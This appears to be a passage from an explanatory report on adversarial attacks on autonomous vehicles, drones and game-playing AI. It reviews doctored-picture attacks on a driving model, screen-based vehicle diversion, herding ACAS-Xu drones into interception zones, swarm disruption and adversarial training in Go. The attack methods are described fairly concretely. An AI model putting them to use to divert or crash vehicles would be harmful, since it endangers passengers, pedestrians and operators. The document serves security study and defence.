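Designers can respond by improving the estimate of $p$ or by raising the threshold. A box off the road won't move into a car's path, so a more accurate planner would assign it a risk close to zero and drive past. This improvement doesn't put pedestrians at greater risk. The weaknesses described in *Too Afraid to Drive* therefore look repairable, although the planner would still have to allow for the possibility that a box might hide a child.

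### The dilemma between yielding and being blocked

A better estimate doesn't help when the obstacle is a person who might step into the road. The designer can then make the car harder to block only by making it accept more risk, and the car can't tell a hostile pedestrian from an innocent one until it is too late. Suppose a company's cars met 10,000 scenes that each carried a 0.5% risk of hitting someone. If the cars stopped for any risk above 1 in 10,000, they would stop in every scene. If the company raised that threshold to 1 in 100, they would drive on every time and hit about 50 people. Making the car unpredictable at crossings has a similar problem, because it also frightens genuine pedestrians.

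Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, encountered the dilemma while preparing an attack. They wanted to trick a simulated car into seeing a stop sign where there was none, so they needed a driving system that obeys stop signs. They tried 27 systems that had done well in a CARLA driving competition, but only SimLingo reliably stopped at a stop sign and kept driving when there wasn't one. The researchers suggest that the others learned to give stop signs a low priority because the competition penalises running one only lightly. Since those systems often didn't stop at real stop signs, a false one would probably not have stopped them either.

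The harm from stopping, $S$ in the formula, varies, however. It is small for an empty taxi on a quiet street, but much larger when an attacker is punching a passenger's windows or an ambulance is waiting behind the taxi. A car that took account of this could accept slightly more risk when its passengers were in danger, for example by creeping away once the attacker stepped back. But an attacker standing directly in front could still keep it from leaving, because driving on would almost certainly injure him.

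A human driver would also have to stop for that attacker, so it seems right for designers to accept that people on foot can block their cars, and to work on shortening the blockade and getting help to the passengers. They shouldn't accept cars stopping for boxes or misread signs, because they can train a car to ignore these without endangering anyone.

### Two pedestrians in flowered shirts

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues took a picture of a red camellia and hid in it a pattern that resembles a stop sign to a neural network. They printed the picture on simulated pedestrians' T-shirts and removed the stop sign from a junction in CARLA. SimLingo then drove past the pedestrians 10 times in each version of the test. They counted a run as a success only if the car stopped completely because it reported a stop sign.

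A single pedestrian never stopped the car, because the picture on one shirt was too small. The team split the picture between two pedestrians, one slightly behind the other, so that the halves lined up from the camera's position. The car never stopped when the pair stood still, but it stopped in 5 of 10 runs when they walked along the pavement at about the car's speed. Walking kept the picture in view for longer, and the car had already slowed down by the time it reached the junction.

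The hidden pattern may have contributed very little. Two walking pedestrians stopped the car in 5 of 10 runs with the doctored picture of a camellia on their shirts, in 3 with the ordinary picture, and in 1 with plain shirts. With so few runs, a gap at least as large as 5 against 3 would appear about 65% of the time even if both pictures worked equally well. SimLingo also reported more stop signs per detected pedestrian with the ordinary picture than with the doctored one. There is better evidence that two walking pedestrians are more effective than one, who never stopped the car. If the number of pedestrians made no difference, a gap as large as 5 against 0 would appear only about 3% of the time.

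SimLingo made a mistake by stopping for a flower on a T-shirt, which a human driver wouldn't do. The mistake was mild, because the car waited briefly and then drove on. SimLingo tends to detect stop signs near junctions anyway. With no pedestrians and no stop sign present, it still reported a stop sign in an average of six image frames per run.

More worryingly, SimLingo reported the pedestrians less often when they wore the doctored picture, in an average of 1.6 frames per run compared with 4.6 when they wore plain shirts. The pedestrians stayed on the pavement in this experiment. If they had stepped into the road, a car that mistook them for a sign might have reacted too late, so the attackers could be putting themselves in danger.

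The attack depends on two people keeping pace with a slow car and staying lined up with its camera. But it takes no technical skill, since the plain flower also worked in some runs. Someone could trigger the fault by accident.

### Driving a passenger to the wrong place

Sun and colleagues' JackZebra attack diverts a self-driving car by showing it deceptive pictures on a screen at the rear of a hostile car. They tested it in CARLA, with the attacker about 12 metres ahead, on SimLingo and on TCP, a smaller network that also drives mainly by camera. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each.

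At one junction, for instance, the victim's navigation called for a left turn. When the attacker saw through its rear camera that the victim was starting to drift left, it showed a picture that pulled the victim's steering about six degrees to the right, and the victim went straight on. The victim's steering followed the attacker's changes about three-quarters of the time, which was enough because the attacker kept correcting the errors.

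Every junction gives the victim another chance to return to its own route. TCP followed the attacker on all 13 routes with one junction, 11 of 13 with two and 10 of 13 with three. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to simulator crashes, traffic lights that separated the two cars, and roads too narrow for the cars to keep their positions. Busy streets should therefore make a long diversion harder, although heavy traffic didn't prevent one on the only route where they tested it. Heavy rain and a low sun sometimes prevented the diversion by blurring the camera image or changing its colours.

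A passenger might not notice anything wrong. During the attack, the victim had a steady car to follow, so it braked hard an average of 44 times per trip, compared with 97 when it drove the same routes normally. But at two of five stop signs, it stopped once behind the attacker and then followed it through without making its own stop. Without the attack, it obeyed all five.

A human taxi driver who knew the destination would not change course because of a picture on the car in front. The attacked car's navigation system kept supplying the correct turns, but the picture influenced its driving more than the route did. Correcting this would not make the car more dangerous to anyone else, whereas making a car less willing to yield to pedestrians would.

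Correcting it may still be difficult. Sun and colleagues tried a filter that smooths unusually sharp contrasts in the camera image, which deceptive patterns often have. On routes with one junction, the attack's success fell from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. But in the four additional runs where the attack failed, the victim followed the attacker for 98 to 99% of the route before drifting away, so a passenger would still have arrived almost exactly where the attacker wanted. The attacker also doesn't need the victim's exact software, because pictures prepared with one version of TCP also steered a version with a different internal design.

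Sun and colleagues report that the attack also worked outside the simulator, though only on small model cars indoors. A phone served as the attacker's screen, and a server steered the victim car over WiFi. A full-size robotaxi may be harder to divert if it uses lidar and a detailed map as well as cameras, because a picture on a screen doesn't change the road shape that lidar measures.

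## Can a hostile drone push a delivery drone off its route?

A hostile drone can push a delivery drone off its route by triggering its collision-avoidance system, which turns the delivery drone away from any aircraft it detects that might hit it. By choosing when and from which side to approach, the attacker can steer the delivery drone. Unlike a car, which an attacker can divert only where the road branches, a drone has no road to confine it. In simulation, a hostile drone has steered a delivery drone to a place where thieves could catch it, without touching it, tampering with it or showing it a deceptive picture.

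### How ACAS-Xu chooses a turn

Many airliners carry TCAS, which advises pilots how to avoid a collision but works only if both aircraft have it. ACAS X is a newer family of systems without that limit, and ACAS-Xu is its version for drones. *Autonomous drone interception with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attacker could use ACAS-Xu against the drone that carries it.

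ACAS-Xu uses five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, the direction it is flying, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Both directions are angles measured from the drone's own heading. The system looks these numbers up in precomputed tables to find the probability of a conflict for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, left and right. The drone can then follow the advisory with the lowest probability. None of the advisories involves climbing or descending.

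In the simulation by Bertoin and colleagues, a weak turn changes the drone's heading by 8.6 degrees and a full turn by 17.2 degrees. The simulation updates the drone's position once a second, so five or six full turns would point it at right angles to its old course in about as many seconds. When the advisory is "clear of conflict", the drone turns back towards its destination by up to 17.2 degrees a second.

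Suppose a hostile drone approaches from the front right and the tables rate a left turn as safest, so the delivery drone turns left. If the hostile drone then moves to the new front right, the delivery drone turns left again. Bertoin and colleagues argue that the system is exploitable because it is deterministic. The same situation always produces the same advice, so an attacker can learn where to fly to cause a given turn.

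Delivery drones have to keep their avoidance systems. *Toward collision-free trajectory for autonomous and pilot-controlled unmanned aerial vehicles* (2023) notes that drones need to detect and avoid traffic that doesn't cooperate with them. Randomizing the systems' advice would endanger harmless aircraft too, just as an unpredictable car endangers genuine pedestrians.

A robotaxi company can keep its driving policy secret, but ACAS-Xu is an industry standard, so an attacker trained against it might be able to divert drones from several manufacturers. Only members of the standards bodies can obtain the official tables, but Bertoin and colleagues' open-source simulator also runs with a model that imitates those tables.

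### A simulated hijacking

The simulation contains two drones on a flat, empty plane. The victim is a delivery drone that flies towards its delivery zone at a constant 400 feet per second and turns as ACAS-Xu advises. The attacker can change its speed and heading, and it tries to bring the victim to a separate interception zone. It doesn't need a net or a weapon, because an accomplice could be waiting there.

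The attacker learned by reinforcement learning, and its reward was designed to favour a direct diversion. It earns something only when the victim comes closer to the interception zone than at any earlier moment of the flight, without also setting a new record for closeness to the delivery zone. The reward grows while this continues. If the victim comes 100 feet closer in each of three successive seconds, the attacker earns 100, then 200, then 300. A second without such progress resets the reward to zero, so the attacker can't profit from repeatedly pushing the victim away and letting it return. (The formula in the paper has a sign reversed, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

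Bertoin and colleagues trained three attackers with different top speeds, each for 6 million steps (about 69 days of simulated flight). They then tested them in 100,000 simulations with varying starting positions.

| Attacker's top speed | Compared with the victim | Successful diversions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 feet per second | 75% | almost none |
| 600 feet per second | 150% | 37% or 34% |
| 1,000 feet per second | 250% | 94% |

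The paper gives the middle attacker's success rate as 37% in its table and 34% in its text. With so many simulations, chance would not explain the gap, so one figure is probably a mistake or from another set of runs. The table also lists the slowest attacker's success rate as ">1%", which must be a misprint for "<1%", since the text describes its successes as very rare.

### Why the attacker has to be faster

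To explain these differences, Bertoin and colleagues define an area of influence, a disc centred on the delivery zone with radius

$$R = \frac{v_a}{v_t}\, d$$

Here $v_a$ is the attacker's top speed, $v_t$ is the victim's speed and $d$ is the victim's distance from its delivery zone. A victim 10,000 feet away will arrive in 25 seconds. In that time the middle attacker can fly 15,000 feet, which is its radius of influence. The radius is 25,000 feet for the fastest attacker and 7,500 feet for the slowest. The disc contains every starting point from which the attacker could reach the delivery zone no later than the victim.

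The two faster attackers almost always succeeded when they started inside their discs. They also succeeded from slightly farther away, perhaps because ACAS-Xu reacts before the two aircraft meet. The middle attacker's 37% success rate therefore seems to reflect how often it started too far away, rather than how often the victim resisted. A criminal who knew the destination and waited near it could expect to succeed more often.

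The slowest attacker almost never succeeded, even from inside its disc. When it got in the way, the victim turned aside, overtook it and returned to its course, pulling ahead by at least 100 feet every second. A single threat achieves little because the victim can undo a right-angle turn in about six seconds, so the attacker has to stay close and keep threatening it.

In one successful flight, the middle attacker approached at full speed, then slowed to about the victim's speed so that it could steer more precisely. It had to accelerate above 400 feet per second several times to keep control.

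An operator could in principle protect a delivery drone by making it faster than likely attackers. But the attacker's drone carries no parcel and needs to fly only a short distance, so its owner can more easily trade range for speed.

### Two situations in which the fastest attacker failed

Some victims started so close to their delivery zone that even the fastest attacker couldn't interfere in time. The formula gives the same result, because the radius of influence shrinks as the victim approaches its destination. At 1,000 feet away, the victim needs only 2.5 seconds to arrive, and the fastest attacker can influence it only from within about 2,500 feet.

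In other failures, the delivery zone lay between the victim's starting point and the interception zone, so the attacker had to get the victim past its destination. Sometimes the attacker couldn't change the victim's path enough, and the victim reached the delivery zone.

The attacker's reward may be part of the problem. When both zones lie in the same direction, a victim flying towards the interception zone also gets closer to its delivery zone than it has been before, so the attacker earns nothing for this progress. Bertoin and colleagues expect that adjusting the reward would help, but they didn't try it because they only wanted to show that the attack was possible.

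The two situations don't offer a delivery company much protection. The simulation varied the position of the interception zone, but a real attacker would choose the position and could avoid unfavourable ones. Starting close to the destination would be a more reliable defence, but a company can't arrange that for every customer.

### Would it work on a real delivery drone?

The simulated speeds and turns are far from realistic. The victim flies at 400 feet per second, or about 440 km/h, while small delivery drones typically cruise at around 100 km/h. The attacker that succeeded 94% of the time could reach almost 1,100 km/h, close to the speed of sound. A full turn by the victim requires a sideways acceleration of about 3.7 times gravity. The attacker may turn by 90 degrees in one second, which would require more than 40 times gravity at its top speed.

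If only the ratio of the speeds mattered, the attack would be more practical. Against a drone flying at 100 km/h, the middle attacker would need to reach 150 km/h and the fastest 250 km/h, and racing drones fly at speeds in this range. A full turn by the victim would then require less than 1 g of acceleration. But ACAS-Xu uses the actual speeds and distances, so it may advise slow and fast drones differently. The experiment would have to be repeated at realistic speeds.

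It's also unclear how many small delivery drones could carry ACAS-Xu. Bertoin and colleagues describe it as a system for future aircraft and say its tables, which take up about 5 gigabytes, are hard to fit into small drones. Researchers have tried to replace the tables with compact neural networks, but these would need their own certification. A drone with cameras or another avoidance method might respond quite differently to the same attacker, although an attacker could exploit any system that reliably turns away from threats.

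ACAS-Xu would normally be the last of several protections. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) describes three layers recommended by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency: planning flights so that they don't conflict, keeping aircraft apart during the flight, and avoiding a collision when the other layers have failed. Bertoin and colleagues simulated only the third. Flight planning wouldn't stop an intruder that had filed no plan, but the second layer might move the victim away before ACAS-Xu had to act. That layer could also let the attacker push the victim from farther away.

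The attack also requires the victim to detect the attacker. In Panda and Guo's simulation, the victim locates other aircraft from their radio broadcasts. Such a victim wouldn't detect a hostile drone that broadcast nothing, so the hostile drone couldn't push it off its route, but could still hit it.

Real airspace would give both sides more options. The simulated victim can't climb, slow down or land, and no operator monitors it. A real operator might notice the drone drifting further off its route and intervene. Buildings might block the attacker's path, or give it something to push the victim into. When they published their method, Bertoin and colleagues only predicted that it would work with height added.

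A competent human pilot would probably have escaped at least some of these attacks. After the third or fourth near miss from the same side, a pilot would suspect that the other aircraft was doing it deliberately and could climb over it or land somewhere safe. ACAS-Xu treats the encounter as a collision to avoid and takes no account of where the turns are leading, so a series of individually correct turns can deliver the parcel to a thief. The fault lies in using the system without a check on the whole route, and designers can add one without weakening the drone's collision avoidance.

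### Flight tests and related attacks

The idea dates back at least to 2015, when Pierpaoli and colleagues used it to alter a drone's flight path. Li, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance*, later designed an attacker that doesn't need to know the robot's avoidance method in advance. It first approaches the robot repeatedly to learn where the robot is going and how close it can get before the robot reacts. It then acts as an obstacle, records how the robot steers around it, and fits a statistical model to these reactions. It uses this model to herd the robot into a trap, such as a pothole or a cage.

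This makes secrecy look like a weaker defence, because the attacker only needs to see the robot's movements. But Li, He and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation, on a flat surface, and assumed the attacker observes everything without error. They also assumed the attacker is faster than the victim, an advantage that proved decisive against ACAS-Xu.

No one seems to have independently replicated the ACAS-Xu attack or tested it in flight. *Hijacking an autonomous delivery drone equipped with the ACAS-Xu system* describes a very similar simulation, but the two papers appear to come from the same project.

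Later work in three dimensions studies attacks that interfere with a drone's sensors or position data, rather than relying on the attacker's movements alone. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) trains an attacker to bring a drone to a chosen point by deciding when to interfere with its sensors. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), false position data makes nearby obstacles seem farther away. The drones could still reach their destinations, so the paper measures how the attack changes their routes and their distance from obstacles.

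Researchers have steered real drones, but by deceiving their cameras. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), a drone carrying printed patterns led another drone that was programmed to follow people. The victim's average distance from the attacker's chosen path was 0.47 metres, compared with 0.57 metres in a flight where it followed a person and there was no attacker. The difference is small, so the average is weak evidence of control, although the researchers also report seeing the victim follow the attacker.

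UC Irvine (2026) reports an attack on three commercial drones, including the DJI Mini 4 Pro. A person holds an umbrella with a pattern that the drone's tracking system misreads as someone moving away. The drone flies closer to keep its distance constant, until the person can catch it in a net or make it crash. Both experiments exploit a drone's instructions to follow somebody, so they provide little evidence about a delivery drone designed to keep clear of everyone.

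### One intruder in a swarm

*SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) provides the best physical demonstration of an attack through movement alone. The target was a swarm of four drones that coordinate their flight to carry an object on strings to a destination. A hostile drone flew between the leader and one of its followers. The leader swerved away from it and into a moving obstacle, which the swarm could avoid when no attacker was present. When the researchers repeated this with real drones in their laboratory, the whole swarm fell to the ground.

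The swarm's avoidance method treats every nearby object as if it pushed the drone away. In the classic version, which Li, He and colleagues also use, the strength of the push is

$$F = k\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - \frac{1}{\rho_0}\right)\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the distance to the object, $\rho_0$ is the distance at which the drone starts to react, and $k$ sets the overall strength. Suppose the drone starts to react at 10 metres. An obstacle 5 metres away then pushes it with a strength of $0.004k$, and an attacker 2.5 metres away on the other side pushes it with $0.048k$, twelve times as much. The drone adds up the pushes and the pull of its destination, and moves towards the obstacle. The obstacle pushes back harder as the gap closes, but if it is also moving, this may happen too late.

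Jung and colleagues built a program to find such failures automatically. It places an attack drone near the swarm and gives it a simple strategy, such as flying between two victims or pushing one against its direction of travel. It then repeats the flight without the attack drone to see how much of the swarm's behaviour the attack drone caused. If the attack drone affected the swarm in a new way, the program tries a slightly different version of the same attack. Otherwise, it tries a very different one.

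The attacker knows the swarm's algorithm but can't access its software. Ramming a victim or blocking the destination doesn't count as a successful attack. A flight counts as a failure if a victim crashes into something other than the attacker or if the mission takes more than about twice as long as usual. In 24 hours of testing on each of four swarm algorithms, the testing program found 4,684 failed flights. Jung and colleagues traced these to 42 distinct flaws, and the algorithms' developers confirmed all of them.

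About 65% of the failed flights involved a delay rather than a crash, so most were denials of service. But 28 of the 42 distinct flaws caused crashes. As with the search for cruise-control crashes, the number of failures doesn't reliably indicate how often an attacker would succeed.

Some of the flaws were simple oversights. In one algorithm, the leader had no rule for avoiding the other drones in its swarm, because the developers assumed it would always fly ahead of them. Another algorithm kept waiting for a crashed drone to finish its task, so an attacker who destroyed one drone could hold up the rest indefinitely.

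All four algorithms came from research projects, so these results don't show that commercial fleets have similar faults. *RSFuzz* (2024) also criticises the search method for low precision and heavy computing demands. Delivery drones don't usually fly in formation, but many may share the air around a depot, and a drone that swerves to avoid an intruder could force its neighbours to swerve too.

More recent studies show how disruption spreads through a swarm, although their attackers falsify data. Yao and Dash (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, give one drone a false satellite position, which makes others veer off course and collide. Their first tool for finding such attacks succeeded in 48.8% of cases on average against a popular swarm algorithm, but found none in swarms connected in other ways. A second tool had a similar success rate and worked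 on every algorithm they tested. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* reports, from tests in simulation and on small Crazyflie drones, that a single piece of false data can push robots off course or make them collide.

A setting that prevents one failure in a swarm may cause another. To stop the leader from swerving into obstacles, Jung and colleagues made the drones react to objects from twice as far away. This conflicted with their fix for a different flaw, so they compromised on a distance halfway between the old and new values. In another algorithm, the drones hit each other while avoiding other objects because they were too sensitive, so the researchers made them less cautious.

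Jung and colleagues reran the same search for 24 hours on each algorithm and found that the repairs had removed the flaws they targeted. Applying all of an algorithm's repairs together added between 2.2% and 11.4% overhead, which seems modest. However, repeating the same search can't show how the repaired swarms would cope with an attacker whose strategy isn't among the few the program uses.

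## Does training against attackers make a system robust?

Adversarial training protects a system well against the attackers it trains with. But when researchers trained new attackers against humanoids and Go programs hardened this way, the new attackers won again. Studies of robust driving report better results, but the recent ones don't describe training a new attacker against the finished car.

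Researchers first freeze the victim and train an attacker against it. They then freeze the attacker and train the victim to withstand it, usually while the victim also plays ordinary games. They repeat both steps with the improved victim and a new attacker for as many rounds as their resources allow.

The aim is to find a policy $\pi$ whose worst possible result is as good as it can be:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\alpha \in A} V(\pi,\alpha)$$

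$V$ is the victim's expected return, and $A$ contains every attacker that could exist. After $n$ rounds the loop has produced only a small set of them, $A_n$, and

$$\min_{\alpha \in A_n} V(\pi,\alpha) \;\ge\; \min_{\alpha \in A} V(\pi,\alpha)$$

because the worst of a few attackers can't do more harm than the worst of all attackers. A hardened system's score against its training partners is therefore an upper limit on its robustness. To learn how far below that limit the system really is, somebody has to train a fresh attacker against the finished version.

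### One round with the humanoid runner

Gleave and colleagues retrained the simulated runner that kept falling over in front of an opponent lying on the ground. After one round of training against that opponent, the opponent's share of wins fell from 87% to about 10%.

A runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to get past a normal blocker, so the team trained another runner against a random mixture of both opponents. This runner resisted the attacker just as well, but the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from 48%.

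Whether this is a good bargain depends on how common attackers are. Suppose a share $a$ of the runner's opponents are the known attacker and the rest are normal blockers. Retraining saves 77 games in 100 against the attacker and loses 9 in 100 against the others, so the runner breaks even when

$$77a = 9(1-a), \qquad a = \frac{9}{86} \approx 0.105$$

The retrained runner does better overall only if that attacker makes up more than about one in ten of its opponents. Hostile drivers are much rarer than that on public roads. A carmaker might still accept slightly worse driving in ordinary traffic if the attacks caused far worse crashes than the extra everyday mistakes, but it would have to measure the harm from both.

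The team then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had. They still lay on the ground, but they tripped the runner, which the first attacker had never touched. Gleave and colleagues found this encouraging, because confusing the runner no longer seemed to work. However, the new attackers also beat the original runner, so it could evidently have been tripped all along.

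### KataGo learns from its defeats

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether a much larger effort would succeed. They studied three defences for Go programs, starting with one that KataGo's developer had added after researchers found the ring attack.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on hand-made positions that contained the dangerous rings. At first, 0.08% of the games KataGo played against itself started from these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original ring attacker.

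Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, although KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with 64. Training the attacker took about 6% of the computing power used to train that network.

This attacker, which didn't need a ring, set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and then had to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position prohibited that capture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survived. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves it forbids.

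Ring attacks also still worked. Another new attacker used one to win 65% of its games against KataGo, which was searching 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the program's training. By May, the ring attacker was winning 3% of its games, and the gift-collecting attacker had lost all 200.

The team responded with an attacker that builds a larger, oblong ring, which won 75% of games at 4,096 positions per move. Training it from an older attacker took another 293 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's May network. An attacker who already had the older program could therefore get past more than a year of repairs with less than 1% of the computing used to train the victim.

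### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had to wait for somebody to discover each attack. Tseng and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and defense, starting with the original KataGo network and the original ring attacker. In every round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Its training data also included the games from all earlier rounds, which probably helped it keep its defenses against earlier attackers.

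Each retrained victim soon beat its latest attacker in more than 95% of games when it searched 256 positions per move. The victims rarely won every game, even though the attackers played badly in every other respect. The final victim also beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. But the ninth attacker, which the team trained for longer than the others, won 59% of games against the final victim when that victim searched 4,096 positions per move.

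For a more independent test, the team started with an early attacker that had learned to beat the original KataGo only when KataGo played almost without search. They trained it directly against the final victim, skipping the versions in between. The attacker used a ring, as all nine attackers from the loop had, and won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. It needed less than 5% of the victim's computing power.

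These attacks would look nearly the same to a person. The rings and the stones inside them vary in size and position, but an amateur can stop every attack by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring is captured. The victims had thousands of chances to learn this general defense but seem to have learned defenses against particular shapes instead.

The nine rounds of training did help when the victim searched longer. When the final victim searched 4,096 positions per move, the attacker that had won 81% of games won only 4%. At that setting, the original ring attacker had beaten the original KataGo in 97% of games. However, a car doesn't have time for such long searches.

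The hardened program also became worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both used equal search. The hardening added about 6,600 processor-days of computing, and training the attackers used 18 times as much of that computing as training the victim's defences. The fresh attacker required about 1,400 processor-days.

Blocking an attack that somebody had already found took much less computation than finding it. In the first round, the victim's results against the original ring attacker stopped improving after about 14 processor-days of training, while that attacker had taken more than 2,200 to train. A defender who has seen the attack in advance therefore has a large advantage, but an attacker can choose one the defender hasn't seen.

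### Changing the network

KataGo's developer suspected that the weakness came from the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and this rule might fail when the group forms a large ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program plays at the level of the best humans when it searches 32,768 positions per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adapted ring attacker still beat it in 78% of games. The original attacker, which had never played a program of this kind, won 2.5% of games against it.

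| Hardened program | Fresh attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Collects gifts | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
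| Vision transformer | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is so high because the transformer had little training and the figure includes all of the older attacker's training. Adapting that attacker took less training than the transformer received.

The experiment shows that convolution isn't the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A program that always trains against copies of itself may learn a way of evaluating groups that works in nearly all of its games but fails on rings. They didn't test this explanation.

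ResTNet, another attempt from 2024, combines the two kinds of network. It handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

### Why Go should have been an easy case

KataGo plays far better than any human, so it could lose some skill and still play well. An attacker can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, which is a narrow range of actions compared with a driver's. Go is also zero-sum, so in principle a program doesn't have to give up ordinary strength to become robust. The defenders also knew from the beginning which weakness to repair.

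Tseng and colleagues propose calling a system human-robust if there is no moment when a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could take over and reliably get a substantially better result. None of their hardened programs met this standard.

They also measure robustness by the attacker's training bill:

$$C_p(\pi) = \min_{\alpha}\,\{\,\text{compute needed to train } \alpha \;:\; \Pr(\alpha \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p\,\}$$

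The attacker $\alpha$ is not allowed to use more computing per move than the victim $\pi$. Experiments can only give an upper bound on the minimum training an attacker needs. If an attack succeeds with 5% as much training as the victim had, the minimum is 5% or less, but if researchers fail to find an attack, they may just have searched badly.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended, real-world tasks. The wider variety of possible attacks seems to support this, but driving also differs from Go in ways that help the defender. A robotaxi company can keep its software private. Its cars also only have to avoid hitting anything, which they can often do by slowing down, whereas a Go player has to beat its opponent.

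Many attackers want the car to slow down. A car that learns to avoid crashes with hostile drivers by braking early will crash less, but it will also be easier to stop. It would appear robust in a study that counted only crashes.

### Training against a varied population

A system that retrains only against its latest attacker can cycle through the same strategies, beating each attacker without becoming harder to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a system that always plays rock loses to an attacker that plays paper. The system retrains to play scissors, the next attacker plays rock, and the system retrains to play paper.

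Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) avoid this by keeping all the old policies. The method finds the best mixture of its policies, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds it to the collection, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if it starts with rock, it adds paper and then scissors. The best mixture then plays each with probability one third, and no new policy can beat it on average.

This takes much more computation than a simple loop. Every addition means training another policy, and each policy must be tested against the others. The number of pairs grows from 45 with ten policies to 4,950 with a hundred. The final system may also be a mixture of many policies, and a carmaker would have to test each of them for safety.

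In Go, the final victim still beat all its old attackers, so circling doesn't explain what happened; the problem was that new kinds of ring kept appearing. A population helps with this only if its members differ in ways that matter. Gleave and colleagues suggested continually adding new agents to keep the population diverse. They also suggested training agents against a fixed opponent for a long time, so that they don't get stuck where small changes no longer help but a very different policy would.

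The evidence from other games is mixed. Training with more varied agents protected Lim and Soh's robots well, while league training in Street Fighter only made policies harder to exploit. Variety seems to make attacks more difficult, and it works best when there are few possible situations.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that if finding attacks took less computing, a Go program might be able to train against enough of them to become fully robust. Attackers used nearly all the computing in their own training loop, so this would remove the main bottleneck. The same methods would presumably also help criminals.

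### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Other methods aim directly for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, a victim that plays its equilibrium policy has zero exploitability. An attacker that departs from the equilibrium cannot gain, and anything it loses goes to the victim.

Counterfactual regret minimisation does this by keeping a tally, for each decision, of how much better the other options would have done, and choosing the options with high tallies more often. Tseng and colleagues note that programs using it have beaten professional poker players, and that DeepNash, which uses a newer method for approximating equilibria, has worked in Stratego, a board game with vastly more possible games than Go. They suggest that DeepNash or PSRO might discover attacks like the ring and train a system to withstand them,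 but they tried neither.

On the road, an equilibrium doesn't give the same guarantee. Suppose two cars meet where only one can pass. A car gets 1 for passing and 0 for waiting, and each car loses 0.75 in a collision. The first number in each cell is the self-driving car's payoff.

| | Other driver goes | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car goes | −0.75, −0.75 | 1, 0 |
| Self-driving car waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

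If the self-driving car goes and the other driver waits, they are in equilibrium, because neither would gain by doing something else. A hostile driver might go anyway. He would end up 0.75 worse off, but he may not mind, and the self-driving car would end up 1.75 worse off than it expected.

Always waiting is the policy with the best worst case, a guaranteed payoff of 0, but two cars that both follow it will never get past each other. Training cars as if every other driver were an enemy would push them towards this standoff. Training them to reach an equilibrium with sensible drivers would leave them exposed to someone willing to crash.

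Lauffer and colleagues' restricted attackers are a compromise, since they only act in ways that would make sense with some partner. Training against them could help a car handle awkward but sensible drivers without teaching it to give up. It wouldn't prepare the car for someone who deliberately blocks the road.

### Training a car against a hostile car

*VCAT* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024) put a hostile car on the same road as the victim. The attacker couldn't interfere with the victim's sensors or controls. The experiments ran in the Highway-env simulator, at three junctions with two cars each. The team trained the attacker against a frozen victim, then retrained the victim against the frozen attacker, and did this only once.

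Collisions are rare early in training, and an attacker that finds one way to cause them tends to repeat it. Cai and colleagues therefore added a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A fixed network with random settings turns each situation into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The extra reward equals the prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar situations.

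The attacker also estimated how well the victim was doing, but the estimate barely helped without curiosity. With both, the attacker caused crashes in 83% of runs at a crossing without traffic lights, compared with 22% for an attacker trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The table shows the crash rates before and after retraining. For comparison, the team also trained attackers with two other standard algorithms, DDPG and TD3. The "random" car simply starts from a random position.

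| Victim | Attacker it faced | Crossing without lights | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Original | VCAT | 83.4% | 23.8% | 46.0% |
| Retrained against random | VCAT | 83.6% | 23.2% | 42.9% |
| Retrained against DDPG | VCAT | 91.8% | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| Retrained against VCAT | Random | 2.0% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
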